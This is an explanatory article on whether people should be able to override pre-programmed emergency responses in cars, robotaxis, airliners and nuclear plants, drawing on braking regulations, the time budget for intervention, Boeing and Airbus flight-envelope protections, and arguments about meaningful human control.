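# Human intervention in autonomous systems with pre-programmed emergency responses

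## What a pre-programmed emergency response is, and when a person could step in

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person controlling it from moment to moment. Many of these systems have emergency responses that their developers chose in advance. A car brakes when its sensors detect a pedestrian in its path, an airliner's flight-control software pushes the nose down when the wing is close to stalling, and a stock exchange halts trading when prices fall past a threshold. The response may be over before the people it affects understand what triggered it, and some of them have no controls within reach to change it.

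A *fixed emergency response* is an action that developers chose in advance and that the system starts automatically when it detects a set condition. It has four parts. The trigger is the condition the system detects. The decision rule links what the system detects to what it does. The action is the braking, steering or halting, and the end state is the situation of the machine and everyone around it afterward. People who argue about whether a human should be able to step in often consider only one of these parts, so it helps to see all four in a real system.

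### The four parts in a braking car and in a robotaxi

Most people have probably ridden in a vehicle with one pre-programmed emergency response, automatic emergency braking. The head of the US road-safety regulator said in Land Line's article *NHTSA* (November 2026) that it is now standard on almost all light vehicles in the country. Many countries outside the United States apply UN Regulation 152, which the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reprints as part of a draft national standard.

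The trigger in Regulation 152 is an imminent collision with a car ahead in the same lane, a pedestrian or a cyclist. The regulation does not define "imminent" in seconds, which leaves manufacturers some freedom. Under its decision rule, the system must warn the driver and brake unless the driver interrupts it, though it may ease off if the danger passes. For a car ahead, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before braking if the system can anticipate the collision that early, and otherwise no later than the start of braking. For pedestrians and cyclists, it only has to come by the time braking starts. The action is a braking demand of at least 5 m/s², a little over half of what a car can reach on a dry road with good grip.

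For the end state, the regulation sets a maximum impact speed. An ordinary passenger car without extra load that approaches a stationary car at 42 km/h must stop without touching it. At 60 km/h, it may still hit the stationary car, but no faster than 35 km/h. These limits apply on a flat, dry road in good light with an unobstructed target. They don't specify where the car stops, which can matter a good deal. *Predictive AEB Activation for Secondary Collision Risk Reduction* describes junctions where braking for one vehicle may leave the car in the path of another.

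The American standard for the same kind of emergency has the same structure but is much more demanding. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires the car to warn the driver of an imminent collision and brake if the driver fails to. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and brake automatically at up to 90 mph.

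Describing a robotaxi requires a few more terms, which *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) takes mostly from J3016, a standard by the engineering body SAE International. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Its *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its developers designed it for, such as particular roads, areas, weather or times of day. J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels. Up to Level 2, a human driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must resume control when the system issues a takeover request. At Level 4 and above, which includes driverless robotaxis, the system has to deal with emergencies on its own.

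When such a vehicle suffers a failure that affects its driving, or leaves its operational design domain, it performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which automatically brings it to a stop because it cannot or should not continue. The resulting stopped state is the *minimal risk condition*, which J3016 describes as "a stable, stopped condition". Brettin and colleagues point out that, despite the name, a stopped vehicle can still pose more risk than society accepts. They argue that a manoeuvre should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre if it stops the vehicle without any analysis of its surroundings. The drafters of new UN rules on automated driving have moved to more modest wording. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows the drafting of vehicle rules, lists a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

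*General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, describes a prototype that stops a car if its electrics and electronics all fail at once. While the car still works normally, a planning unit calculates at least every 250 milliseconds how hard the car should brake if everything failed within the next interval, and sets a hydraulic valve accordingly. If the electronics do fail, stored pressure flows to the brakes through the valve at its current setting and stays constant until the car stops. A weak lock holds the steering wheel in place, but a driver can overcome it with moderate force.

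Slamming on the brakes would be simpler, and Beyerer and colleagues agree that it is typically the safest choice on a dry city street. On a wet road, or on a motorway with another car close behind, it can cause the crash it is meant to prevent. It can also leave the car on a railway crossing. Their prototype instead varies the strength of the braking, up to several times a second. The software sets the strength by a rule that the developers fixed before the trip began, and no machine or person makes any further choice at the moment of failure.

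### Who could intervene, and with what

An *intervention* is any human act that changes what the system does or will do. An *override* is an intervention that takes precedence over the system's own command. A driver who floors the accelerator during automatic braking overrides the system. An engineer who changed the detection threshold a year earlier also intervened, but had no command to override.

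Quite a few people could intervene in one way or another, and they differ a lot in what they can see and touch.

| Person | What they can see | What they can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | The road, mirrors and warnings | Pedals, steering wheel, indicator, settings menu |
| Passenger in a driverless car | The road and perhaps a screen | Doors, perhaps a button that requests a stop |
| On-site operator, such as a test driver or a worker beside a robot | The machine and its surroundings | Manual controls or an emergency-stop button |
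| Remote assistant | Camera images and vehicle data, after a delay | Mouse and keyboard, to confirm a plan or suggest a path |
| Police officer or firefighter | The scene from outside the vehicle | Hand signals, the doors, a telephone line to the operating company |
| Developer | Logs, simulations and test results | The trigger, the decision rule, software updates |
| Regulator | Whatever manufacturers have to document and report | Approvals, recalls, the rules themselves |

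The driver can step in most directly. Regulation 152 obliges manufacturers to let the driver interrupt both the warning and the braking. Any "positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency can count, such as pushing hard on the accelerator or using the indicator. The manufacturer gives a list of these actions to the body that tests the car, but nothing in that clause obliges it to show the list to the driver, so many drivers probably don't know which actions override the system. GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) gives an excerpt from a UN working party in September 2025 where driver override came up. The French representative, concerned about false braking, mentioned hundreds of reports to his country's market surveillance authority. The representative of the carmakers' association OICA replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking.

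In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for automated vehicles that have no manual driving controls. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), part of the reasoning is that a passenger could press the pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the driving system. The proposal would also require onboard systems to control the braking, and would rule out designs in which braking commands could come only from outside the vehicle.

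Remote staff may act as assistants or drivers. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the vehicle still steers and brakes itself. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. Both depend on a radio link, and Brettin and colleagues describe a case where this becomes dangerous. An automated vehicle reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain (the conditions its developers designed it for), and a remote operator guides it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades. The operator can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the automated driving system may be unable to perform a proper minimal risk manoeuvre because it is outside that domain. In that case, the vehicle has no working response unless developers have fitted one that works there without the link.

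Developers and regulators do not intervene during an emergency, but they shape more of the response than anyone in the car does. Their weakness is that they have limited information about the outcomes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE commented in April 2026 that the draft UN rules would require manufacturers to report a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a vehicle that reached it in an unsafe place. SAE added that the draft did not define an unsafe stopping place. A regulator relying on such reports would miss some unsafe outcomes.

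### Before, during and after the response

The phase before the emergency runs from the first design decision until the emergency starts, and it is when people have the most freedom to choose. Developers set thresholds, limits and end states, operating companies decide where and in what weather a vehicle may drive, and regulators write the standards. Drivers also have a limited say. If a car lets them switch off its emergency braking, Regulation 152 allows them to do so only at 10 km/h or less and with at least two deliberate actions, and the function comes back on the next time they start the car.

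Interventions in this phase can take years. NHTSA adopted its braking standard in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029 for large manufacturers. On 24 November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, citing tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). A new UN working group is to study whether manufacturers can avoid false activations in light vehicles and to deliver a revised Regulation 152 by September 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026). For driverless vehicles, UN member countries adopted rules on 24 June 2026 that focus heavily on this phase. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026),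 the rules are built around a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use), together with a safety management system and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road.

The response itself often lasts only seconds. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 1.7 seconds. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s², as it might during a minimal risk manoeuvre with a clear road ahead, it takes about 7 seconds. Both are fixed emergency responses, and whether a person can intervene depends heavily on which one the car is carrying out.

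Once the response has brought the vehicle to a stop, people have minutes or longer to move it, restart it, evacuate it or direct traffic around it. For some mistaken responses, this is the only phase in which the driver's control helps much. Land Line reports that a federal investigation into Freightliner trucks opened with 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle present, and that in some of these cases the truck stopped completely in its travel lane. The most useful thing a driver can do then is drive on.

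Developers and regulators use the same phase to find out what went wrong. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, start from the difficulty of telling a false activation from a justified one in recorded data. When emergency braking prevents a collision, the recording doesn't contain the event that would have justified the braking, so an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without it. The French and American complaints have a related weakness. They show that false braking happens, but without the number of justified activations they are little help in estimating how often. Analysts struggle to classify an activation even with recordings and time, so a driver in the middle of one is unlikely to do so reliably.

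### The time budget

The *time budget* is the time between the first sign that a person could notice and the last moment at which acting still changes the outcome. A person can intervene usefully only if everything they have to do fits into it:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{machine}} < t_{\text{left}}$$

The first four terms depend on the person. The fifth is the machine's delay, such as the time the brakes need to build up pressure or, for a remote operator, the time images and commands take to travel over the network. A remote operator who reacts quickly can therefore still fail to satisfy the inequality if the connection is slow.

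Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System*, use a similar inequality for a car that follows another. The driver's reaction time, the reaction time of the brakes and any spare time must together be no more than a quantity that they call the time margin:

$$TM = \frac{D + v_t^2/2a_t - v_h^2/2a_h}{v_h}$$

Here $D$ is the gap between the cars, $v_h$ and $v_t$ are the speeds of the following car and the car ahead, and $a_h$ and $a_t$ are how hard each can brake. The numerator is the distance the following car can still cover before it has to start braking, assuming the car ahead brakes to a stop. Dividing that distance by the following car's speed gives the time left before it has to start braking.

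For a stationary obstacle, $v_t$ is zero. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead. Its stopping distance is $13.9^2/(2 \times 8)$, or about 12.1 metres. That leaves 7.9 metres, which the car covers in about 0.57 seconds, so it must start braking within that time to stop short of the obstacle.

If a person needs 1.5 seconds to notice, understand, decide and move a foot, the car travels almost 21 metres at this speed and hits the obstacle before the person has touched the brake. (The 1.5 seconds is a round figure for this example; experiments on how quickly drivers take over from automation give a wide range of values.) To stop in time, this person would have needed to see the obstacle from about 33 metres away. Each tenth of a second of delay in the brakes reduces the 0.57 seconds by the same amount. Weaker braking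 also reduces it. At 5 m/s², the minimum required by Regulation 152, the car needs 19.3 metres to stop, which leaves only about 0.05 seconds.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that the system brakes at 8 m/s² because of a false alarm and the person tries to cancel the braking. After 1.5 seconds the car has already slowed to about 1.9 m/s, roughly 7 km/h, and is some 20 centimetres from a standstill. The system obeys the override, but nearly all of the braking has already happened, and a driver following behind has already had to cope with it.

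This second result is less robust than the first. With braking at 5 m/s², the override would arrive while the car was still doing 23 km/h, and it would prevent a full stop in traffic. If the system instead brakes at 8 m/s² but warns the driver 0.8 seconds beforehand, a driver who reacts to the warning can cancel the braking 0.7 seconds after it starts, at about 30 km/h. The original example allows too short a distance for such a warning, because the system would have to detect the obstacle from about 23 metres instead of 20.

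Data from real traffic suggest that very small margins also occur outside the 20-metre example. Liu and colleagues examined 75 dangerous car-following cases recorded in ordinary driving and calculated the time margin when the driver began to brake. The median was 0.5 seconds, and in the most extreme five per cent of cases the margin was zero or less. Because they selected the cases for being dangerous, and the margin assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the road allows, the figures describe emergencies and near-emergencies and are a poor guide to everyday driving.

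Conventional emergency braking makes the problem worse by design. Liu and colleagues place its start at the last moment when full braking or emergency steering can still avoid the crash. Designers wait that long partly to avoid disturbing drivers who have the situation under control. When the braking is justified, a person who first reacts to it therefore has almost no time to do better. The override is then mainly a remedy for braking that should not have started, and it is useful only if the person can recognise the mistake before the car has stopped. Liu and colleagues propose that the system instead take over gradually as the danger grows, which would also give the driver earlier signs to react to.

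People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about design. Some think a person must be able to override the response, because developers will sometimes have set the wrong trigger or action for the situation. Others think the machine should be left to finish, because a person who acts late or misreads the situation is more likely to spoil a good response than to correct a bad one. Still others would control the risk during development, when the people responsible have months to test the response instead of half a second to judge it.

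## The case for keeping a human override

People have argued about overrides for longest in aviation, where computers have relayed pilots' inputs to the control surfaces for decades. The most careful defence of the pilot's final say probably came from Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who had worked with pilots, airlines and aircraft manufacturers for 35 years. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) begins with failures that nobody had planned for. An engine of a United Airlines DC-10 failed catastrophically at Sioux City in 1989, a cargo door failed on a United 747 the same year, and the fuselage of an Aloha Airlines 737 failed over Hawaii.

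Billings wrote that aircraft sometimes fail in "unpredicted and unpredictable ways", and a programmed response covers only the failures that somebody predicted. He wanted people in the cockpit because they can "cope with failures not envisioned by aircraft and aviation system designers". They can pick out a faint signal in noise, reason when they are unsure of the facts, and apply what they know to new situations. Billings thought computers might never match this flexibility. Computers have improved a lot since 1991, so that comparison is dated, but the argument still applies to fixed emergency responses because a more capable computer would still carry out the same action.

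A programmed response can also go wrong in an emergency that its designers foresaw. Some electronic engine controllers of the time cut an engine to idle when they detected that it was turning too fast, whether or not the other engines were running, and pilots could not disable this function. When the other engines are running, the function protects an expensive engine at little risk. On an aircraft that has already lost its other engine, it removes the remaining thrust, and most pilots would rather risk the engine. Billings called this design "potentially insubordinate automation". A pilot could make a better decision than the controller without having better judgement than its designers, because the pilot could take into account whether the other engines were running.

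### Billings's principles and the argument from responsibility

Billings's principles of human-centred automation follow from a premise he considered beyond dispute in civil aviation, that the human operator bears ultimate responsibility for a safe flight. The operator must therefore be in command. To command effectively, the operator must be involved in the flight, which requires information about it. The operator must also be able to monitor the automation, and the automation must behave predictably so that the operator can recognise a fault. Because people also fail, Billings wanted the automation to monitor the pilot, and he wanted each to have information about what the other was trying to do.

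Billings's standard requires much more than an override button. By that standard, a car that lets drivers cancel automatic braking without showing them how gives them command but not the information that makes it useful. Billings also accepted that automation has to perform tasks too urgent for people to perform effectively, so his principles don't rule out fixed emergency responses.

In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings making the moral version of the argument in a conversation about air traffic controllers: "You cannot hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority." According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, US rules make the pilot in command responsible for the outcome of a flight regardless of how much automation is in use, even if that pilot is on the ground.

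This is a good argument for giving an override to anyone the law will blame. It doesn't support giving one to a robotaxi passenger, whom nobody would blame for how the car brakes. One can also accept the premise and restore fairness by leaving the authority with the developers and holding them responsible for the outcome.

People on board have another claim to an override, regardless of who is responsible. They may die if the programmed response is wrong, and without an override they can do nothing about it. In aviation, this claim usually concerns limits on how steeply or how hard a pilot can manoeuvre. A designer sets these limits partly to protect the structure, but a pilot about to hit something would rather damage the aircraft than collide. Billings cites an incident in which the crew of a wide-body airliner had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. He also mentions several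 cases in which pilots exceeded the permitted load on the airframe, and says that nearly all of these aircraft survived, with damage.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Whether a hard limit would have stopped the 50-degree turn depends on where the designers had set it. We also can't infer from a few recoveries how often pilots break an aircraft, or lose control of it, because no limit stopped them. Billings conceded that such emergencies are too rare for either side to easily find empirical support. He still concluded that designers should not take this authority from pilots without "truly compelling reasons", since hard limits put designers "in the position of ultimate command".

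### How Boeing's soft limits work at the controls

Boeing built this philosophy into the 777, its first airliner with fly-by-wire primary controls. Sensors convert the movement of the pilot's wheel, column and pedals into electrical signals, computers use those signals to calculate commands, and hydraulic actuators move the control surfaces. Because software processes the pilot's inputs, designers have to decide what happens when an input would take the aircraft outside the *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it should normally fly.

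In *Boeing B-777*, a chapter written from inside the company, Bartley (2001) distinguishes *envelope protection*, which deters the pilot from exceeding a limit, from *envelope limiting*, which makes exceeding it impossible. Boeing chose protection, whereas Airbus' normal control mode prevents the pilot from exceeding critical limits (*Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection*, 2023).

If a 777 pilot rolls sharply to avoid another aircraft and the bank reaches a preset angle, a motor called a backdrive actuator pushes back against the wheel, making it much heavier to turn. The pilot can feel that the aircraft is at the edge of its envelope, but can keep rolling by pushing harder than the motor. The software also won't let the pilot trim the aircraft to hold a speed below a set minimum or above the maximum, but the pilot can still fly at those speeds by keeping much more force on the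 column.

A pilot can disable all the protections with a switch on the overhead panel. The electronics then bypass the primary flight computers, which contain the protections, and take commands directly from the pilot's controls. Aviation Today (1999) describes this as a single protected switch and gives the MD-90 as another example of the same philosophy, since its pilots can push the throttles through a bar to get emergency thrust.

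The heavy wheel lets the pilot override the system quickly. The pilot already has a hand on it and is pushing in the right direction, so acting takes almost no extra time. The pilot also notices and understands the limit sooner, by feeling the rising force instead of having to look for a message. The overhead switch is slower, since the pilot has to remember it, reach for it and know what the aircraft will do afterwards.

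Soft limits, however, are a favourable example for defenders of overrides. The 777's protections resist something the pilot is already trying to do, so the pilot has an intention before the computer intervenes. Automatic braking starts an action that the driver didn't choose, and the driver has to work out why the car is braking before deciding whether to press the accelerator. The success of the 777's heavy wheel is therefore fairly weak evidence that the accelerator is a good override for a braking car.

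Aviation has not settled on soft limits either. SKYbrary's *SE040* recommends that new aircraft designs include protection against low speed and excessive bank, and allows "hard or soft limits".

### Meaningful human control

Billings wrote mainly about pilots who sit at the controls. Philosophers and engineers have since tried to define human control for machines that nobody is steering. The phrase *meaningful human control* came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two formal conditions in 2018. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, apply both to road vehicles:

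- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons. These can be as general as the wish not to injure anyone or as specific as a passenger's wish to avoid an uncomfortable manoeuvre.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to identify at least one person, in the system's design or its operation, who understands what the system can do and understands that they may have to answer morally for its behaviour.

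Both conditions become harder to meet when developers code the decision years before the emergency. Take a car that brakes to a stop after a failure. The people around it have reasons to care where it stops, such as keeping it off a railway crossing and giving the driver behind room to react. For the car to track those reasons, its developers must have thought of each one and given the system a way to detect the crossing or the car behind. The hydraulic prototype of Beyerer and colleagues partly does this, but once the electronics fail, no new reason can affect the braking.

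Tracing requires that someone on the development side understood how the trigger and the action would work in the conditions the car would meet, and accepted that they might have to answer for the result. If the engineer who chose a braking threshold has left and nobody still at the company can explain it, the company has probably lost the person the decision could be traced to. Putting a driver in the seat doesn't fix this if the driver doesn't understand the threshold either.

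Calvert and colleagues state that the traced person may be a driver or occupant, but equally a designer of the driving system or an employee in a control centre. They add that the two conditions can hold without anyone exercising direct operational control. A robotaxi without pedals could therefore be under meaningful human control, provided that its developers understood it well enough and it responded to the right reasons. The belief that humans must remain in control of machines is not enough on its own to show that a live override is necessary, although people often infer this.

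Tracking provides a stronger argument for overrides. If the car brakes hard for a plastic bag, the driver can see a reason to drive on that the system has failed to detect. An override lets that reason affect what the car does. The value of this depends on how often developers miss such reasons and how reliably drivers act on them, and we can't learn either from the concept of control. The passenger can also still object to having no recourse, because knowing which engineer is responsible doesn't help a person stuck on a railway crossing.

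In his doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) tries to build tracking into the vehicle itself. He interviewed experts on automated vehicles about the reasons that should count in ambiguous everyday traffic, with overtaking a cyclist as a case study, and then translated human reasons into a form that software can process. A supervisory layer works alongside the vehicle's existing motion planner and evaluates possible paths against these reasons, so they can make a difference without anyone touching a control. However, overtaking a cyclist is an ordinary manoeuvre, and an emergency may leave much less room to weigh one person's reasons against another's.

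Suryana also used driving-simulator experiments and the experiences of people who drive partially automated cars to examine whether human control can be measured. Behavioural data captured some aspects of tracking in particular interactions, but he found that tracing "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone". A record of a driver braking therefore doesn't establish that the driver understood the system or their own responsibility for it.

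Suryana goes further in one of the propositions published with the dissertation, arguing that operators will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Such propositions are positions for debate, not experimental results. If this one is right, the driver is an awkward choice for the traced person, because much of the appeal of automated driving is that it relieves people of this vigilance.

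### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that good design can often achieve high levels of both automation and human control. Much of this dispute rests on the assumption that a designer can add automation only by taking control away from people. Shneiderman traces that assumption to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 a person does everything, at level 6 the computer gives the person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Shneiderman replaces this scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control.

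Shneiderman gives the example of a hospital pump for pain medication. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount, so both automation and patient control are low. In the design he favours, the patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more, while sensors and machine learning help to choose the dose and the pump prevents an overdose. Both automation and patient control are higher than with the drip, but the patient cannot override the overdose limit. High human control, as Shneiderman uses the term, is compatible with some hard limits. He also approves of others, such as the interlock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust before the aircraft is on the ground.

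He also makes an exception for airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. He places them in the region of high automation and low human control because "there is no time for human intervention or control", and he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

Shneiderman doesn't put emergency braking in this group, and counts collision avoidance among the automations that augment a driver's abilities. On timing alone, full emergency braking is closer to an airbag than to the pain pump, while a gentle stop leaves a person some time to intervene. His model can't settle such cases yet. He calls for objective measures of control and automation, because without them it is hard to check a designer's claim to have achieved both.

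### When the override is there but nobody can use it

The main objection to keeping a human override is that it can exist formally but be useless in practice. Calvert and colleagues call responsibility nominal when someone holds it formally but could not reasonably be expected to exercise it. They cite takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds for drivers of automated vehicles. Even a driver who took over in 2 seconds would be too late to cancel the false braking in the earlier 20-metre example, because the car would already have stopped. Lawmakers who require human oversight, as in the EU AI Act, face the same difficulty. A nominal override may even leave a driver worse off than having no override, if a manufacturer can blame the driver for a crash because they didn't use it.

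Lack of knowledge can make an override as useless as lack of time. After a 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco in 2013, US accident investigators at the NTSB (2014) recommended better training on when the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, gives no protection against low speed. 777 pilots have plenty of authority, but they can't use it well if they expect a protection that isn't active. According to Calvert and colleagues, the pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes didn't know that the automatic system was installed.

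Billings liked designs in which the automation waits for the pilot's consent before an important step, but he feared that this consent would become perfunctory, even when pilots had enough time and information. A remote assistant who confirms hundreds of sensible plans could easily approve a bad one out of habit.

Defenders of overrides reply that all this is a reason to build better interfaces. Dave McKenney, a United Airlines captain and director of pilot training programmes at a pilots' union, told a session reported by the Flight Safety Foundation that the industry has relied on pilots to step in when automation fails. Pilots must therefore know the aircraft's status at all times and be able to predict what the system is doing. Shneiderman's design rules, which have the same aim, require designers to keep the relevant objects and actions visible, confirm each user action, and make actions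 quick and reversible.

The reply is valid but limited. Putting the information and the override in the same place, as the 777's wheel does, can save a lot of time, but no interface eliminates human reaction time. Earlier warnings would give people more time, but would probably include more false alarms. Designers have plenty of time to work with when a vehicle is making a gentle stop at the roadside or waiting for a remote assistant, but very little during full emergency braking at short range.

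## The case for letting the machine finish its emergency response

Even a person who has time to use an override may use it badly. Times Higher Education's *Kant is my co-driver* notes that many people instinctively demand an override for when a crash is imminent, which is when people do worst, because they panic and have more information than they can process. A driver startled by hard braking might press the accelerator just when the car most needs to slow down.

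In *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, Atkins (2009) reverses the usual arrangement by having the machine override the person. The human operator has final authority until the risk becomes grave. The automation then takes over just in time to restore a safe state, warning the operator first if possible. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on some fighter jets works similarly. Atkins accepts that human ingenuity is critical in situations the automation can't handle, so the proposal depends on the computer recognising both the danger and a safe way out of it.

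### How Airbus' hard limits work

Fly-by-wire Airbus airliners measure their angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), speed, pitch, bank and load factor (the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight). *Airbus Control Laws*, on the pilot reference site Code7700, lists a protection for each in *normal law*, the control mode for ordinary flight.

The angle of attack matters most for preventing a stall. If it grows too large, the air stops following the upper surface of the wing and the wing loses lift. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) describes how the company sets the angle-of-attack limit for high altitude. Test crews fly in direct law, a mode without angle-of-attack protection, and increase the angle until the aircraft shakes badly enough to deter a crew from going further. They repeat this at different speeds because the limit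 falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. Airbus then tunes the protection in normal law so that a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets as much manoeuvrability as possible without exceeding the limit.

In service, the computers compare the measured angle of attack with the limit. Well below the limit, pulling the stick back commands a higher load factor. Close to it, the stick's position sets the angle of attack directly, and pulling the stick fully back commands no more than the maximum angle. With flaps and landing gear retracted, the computers also keep the load factor between −1 and 2.5 g, and the pitch between 15 degrees nose-down and 30 degrees nose-up. If a pilot dives with the stick fully forward, the aircraft will exceed its maximum operating speed, but according to *A320 Flight Control Laws*, an unofficial guide, the pilot's ability to push the nose further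 down falls to zero at about 16 knots above that speed.

Hard limits can help a pilot act faster. Airbus' *Tuning Low Speed Protections* (2023) tells crews who suddenly need the best manoeuvrability, for example after a ground-proximity warning, to rely on the protection and pull the stick fully back if necessary. The pilot decides to climb but doesn't have to judge by feel how close the aircraft is to a stall. A Boeing 777 pilot can push past the soft limit and perhaps gain a little more performance, but has to judge how far it is safe to go.

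The limits apply only while enough of the system works. FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, from a flight-simulator project, and The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law*, from a training site, describe when authority returns to the pilot:

| Control mode | When it applies | Limits that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal law | Ordinary flight, even after a single failure | All of those above |
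| Alternate law | Certain double or triple failures | Fewer, and the aircraft can stall |
| Direct law | Mainly when two or three inertial reference units, which track attitude and motion, fail | No stall protection |
| Abnormal-attitude law | Extreme positions, such as a bank above 125 degrees or the nose more than 50 degrees up | Load factor only |
| Mechanical backup | Loss of all electrical power | None; the pilot has the trim wheel and rudder pedals |

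Airbus' designers partly agree with the defenders of overrides, since abnormal-attitude law returns most of the authority to the pilot once an aircraft is far outside its normal envelope.

When the system hands authority back and its protection is gone, a pilot who has learned to pull the stick fully back has to lower the nose instead to recover from a stall. Airbus therefore tells crews to begin stall recovery immediately if they get a stall warning, since the aircraft may have reverted to an unprotected mode. The system also has to detect its own fault before it can hand authority back. If it doesn't, the protection can act on false data, as it did in 2008 when it pitched down the nose of the Airbus A330 on Qantas Flight 72.

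### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear regulators want plants to manage without human help for much longer than a car or an aircraft could. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says no human action should be necessary for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. Western European regulators have agreed on a similar rule for reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests allowing at least 30 minutes before operators must act in the control room and at least 60 minutes before they must act elsewhere in the plant.

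The rule is based on the premise that operators are most likely to make a mistake right after an emergency begins, when they may be under stress and facing many alarms before they understand what has happened. The risk of error falls as they have more time to consider their decision.

To give them that time, engineers have to build safety systems with enough capacity to work alone, for example enough cooling water that nobody has to start another supply early on. ONR's guide then sets out how to check the timing. Let $T_1$ be the moment when the plant indicates to the operators that it needs a safety system, and $T_p$ the moment when they have diagnosed the problem and planned what to do. The safety analysis can count on manual action only from

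$$T_2 = \max(T_1 + 30\ \text{minutes},\; T_p)$$

The analysis must show that $T_c < T_3$, where $T_c$ is the time at which the operators finish the action and $T_3$ is the last moment at which the system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition.

Suppose operators need 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 8 minutes to start a pump. The analysis still assumes that they begin starting the pump after 30 minutes and finish after 38, so the plant must stay safe without it for at least 38 minutes. If the diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the plant must stay safe for 48. The time-budget inequality still applies, but engineers satisfy it by increasing the time available instead of asking people to be quicker.

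During the 30 minutes, operators can still start a safety system before the automation does, or step in if one fails to work properly. But they shouldn't be able to disable or weaken a working system while a protection signal for it is still active. Operators at Three Mile Island did roughly this in 1979 when they cut back the emergency cooling. *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986) discusses a related requirement in a standard for nuclear safety systems, under which an operator must act deliberately to return the system to normal.

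The 30-minute figure is a convention. ONR acknowledges that it doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, and that training or the design of the controls may matter more than time. The guide also accepts quicker human action in simple cases. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls, can see what is wrong and only ever has to stop the crane.

Car designers could copy the asymmetry more easily than the half hour. A car could let the driver brake earlier or harder than the system, but not release the brakes while the sensors still detect an obstacle. False alarms make this riskier in a car than in a power station. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive but normally leaves the plant in a safe state, whereas a car that stops unnecessarily on a motorway may cause a crash behind it.

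### When human drivers are the greater danger

In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) extend the argument from emergencies to all driving. People arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to impose risks on others who haven't consented. The public tolerates some danger from cars because it values transport, but resents danger that transport doesn't require, as strong support for drink-driving laws shows. Once a driverless car poses less risk to third parties than a human driver does, anyone who takes the wheel adds an unnecessary risk. Sparrow and Howard call such a driver the moral equivalent of a drunk robot and conclude that manual driving should become illegal. They also think it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers.

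Sparrow and Howard also reject the compromise in which the car drives and a person supervises. An ordinary person watching a car that is 99.9% reliable will soon stop paying attention, and may then be too slow to take over. Drivers will also lose their skills as they practise less. A remote operator would have even less chance to understand the situation. They expect injured people to sue manufacturers for offering manual control at all, since offering it would cause foreseeable casualties.

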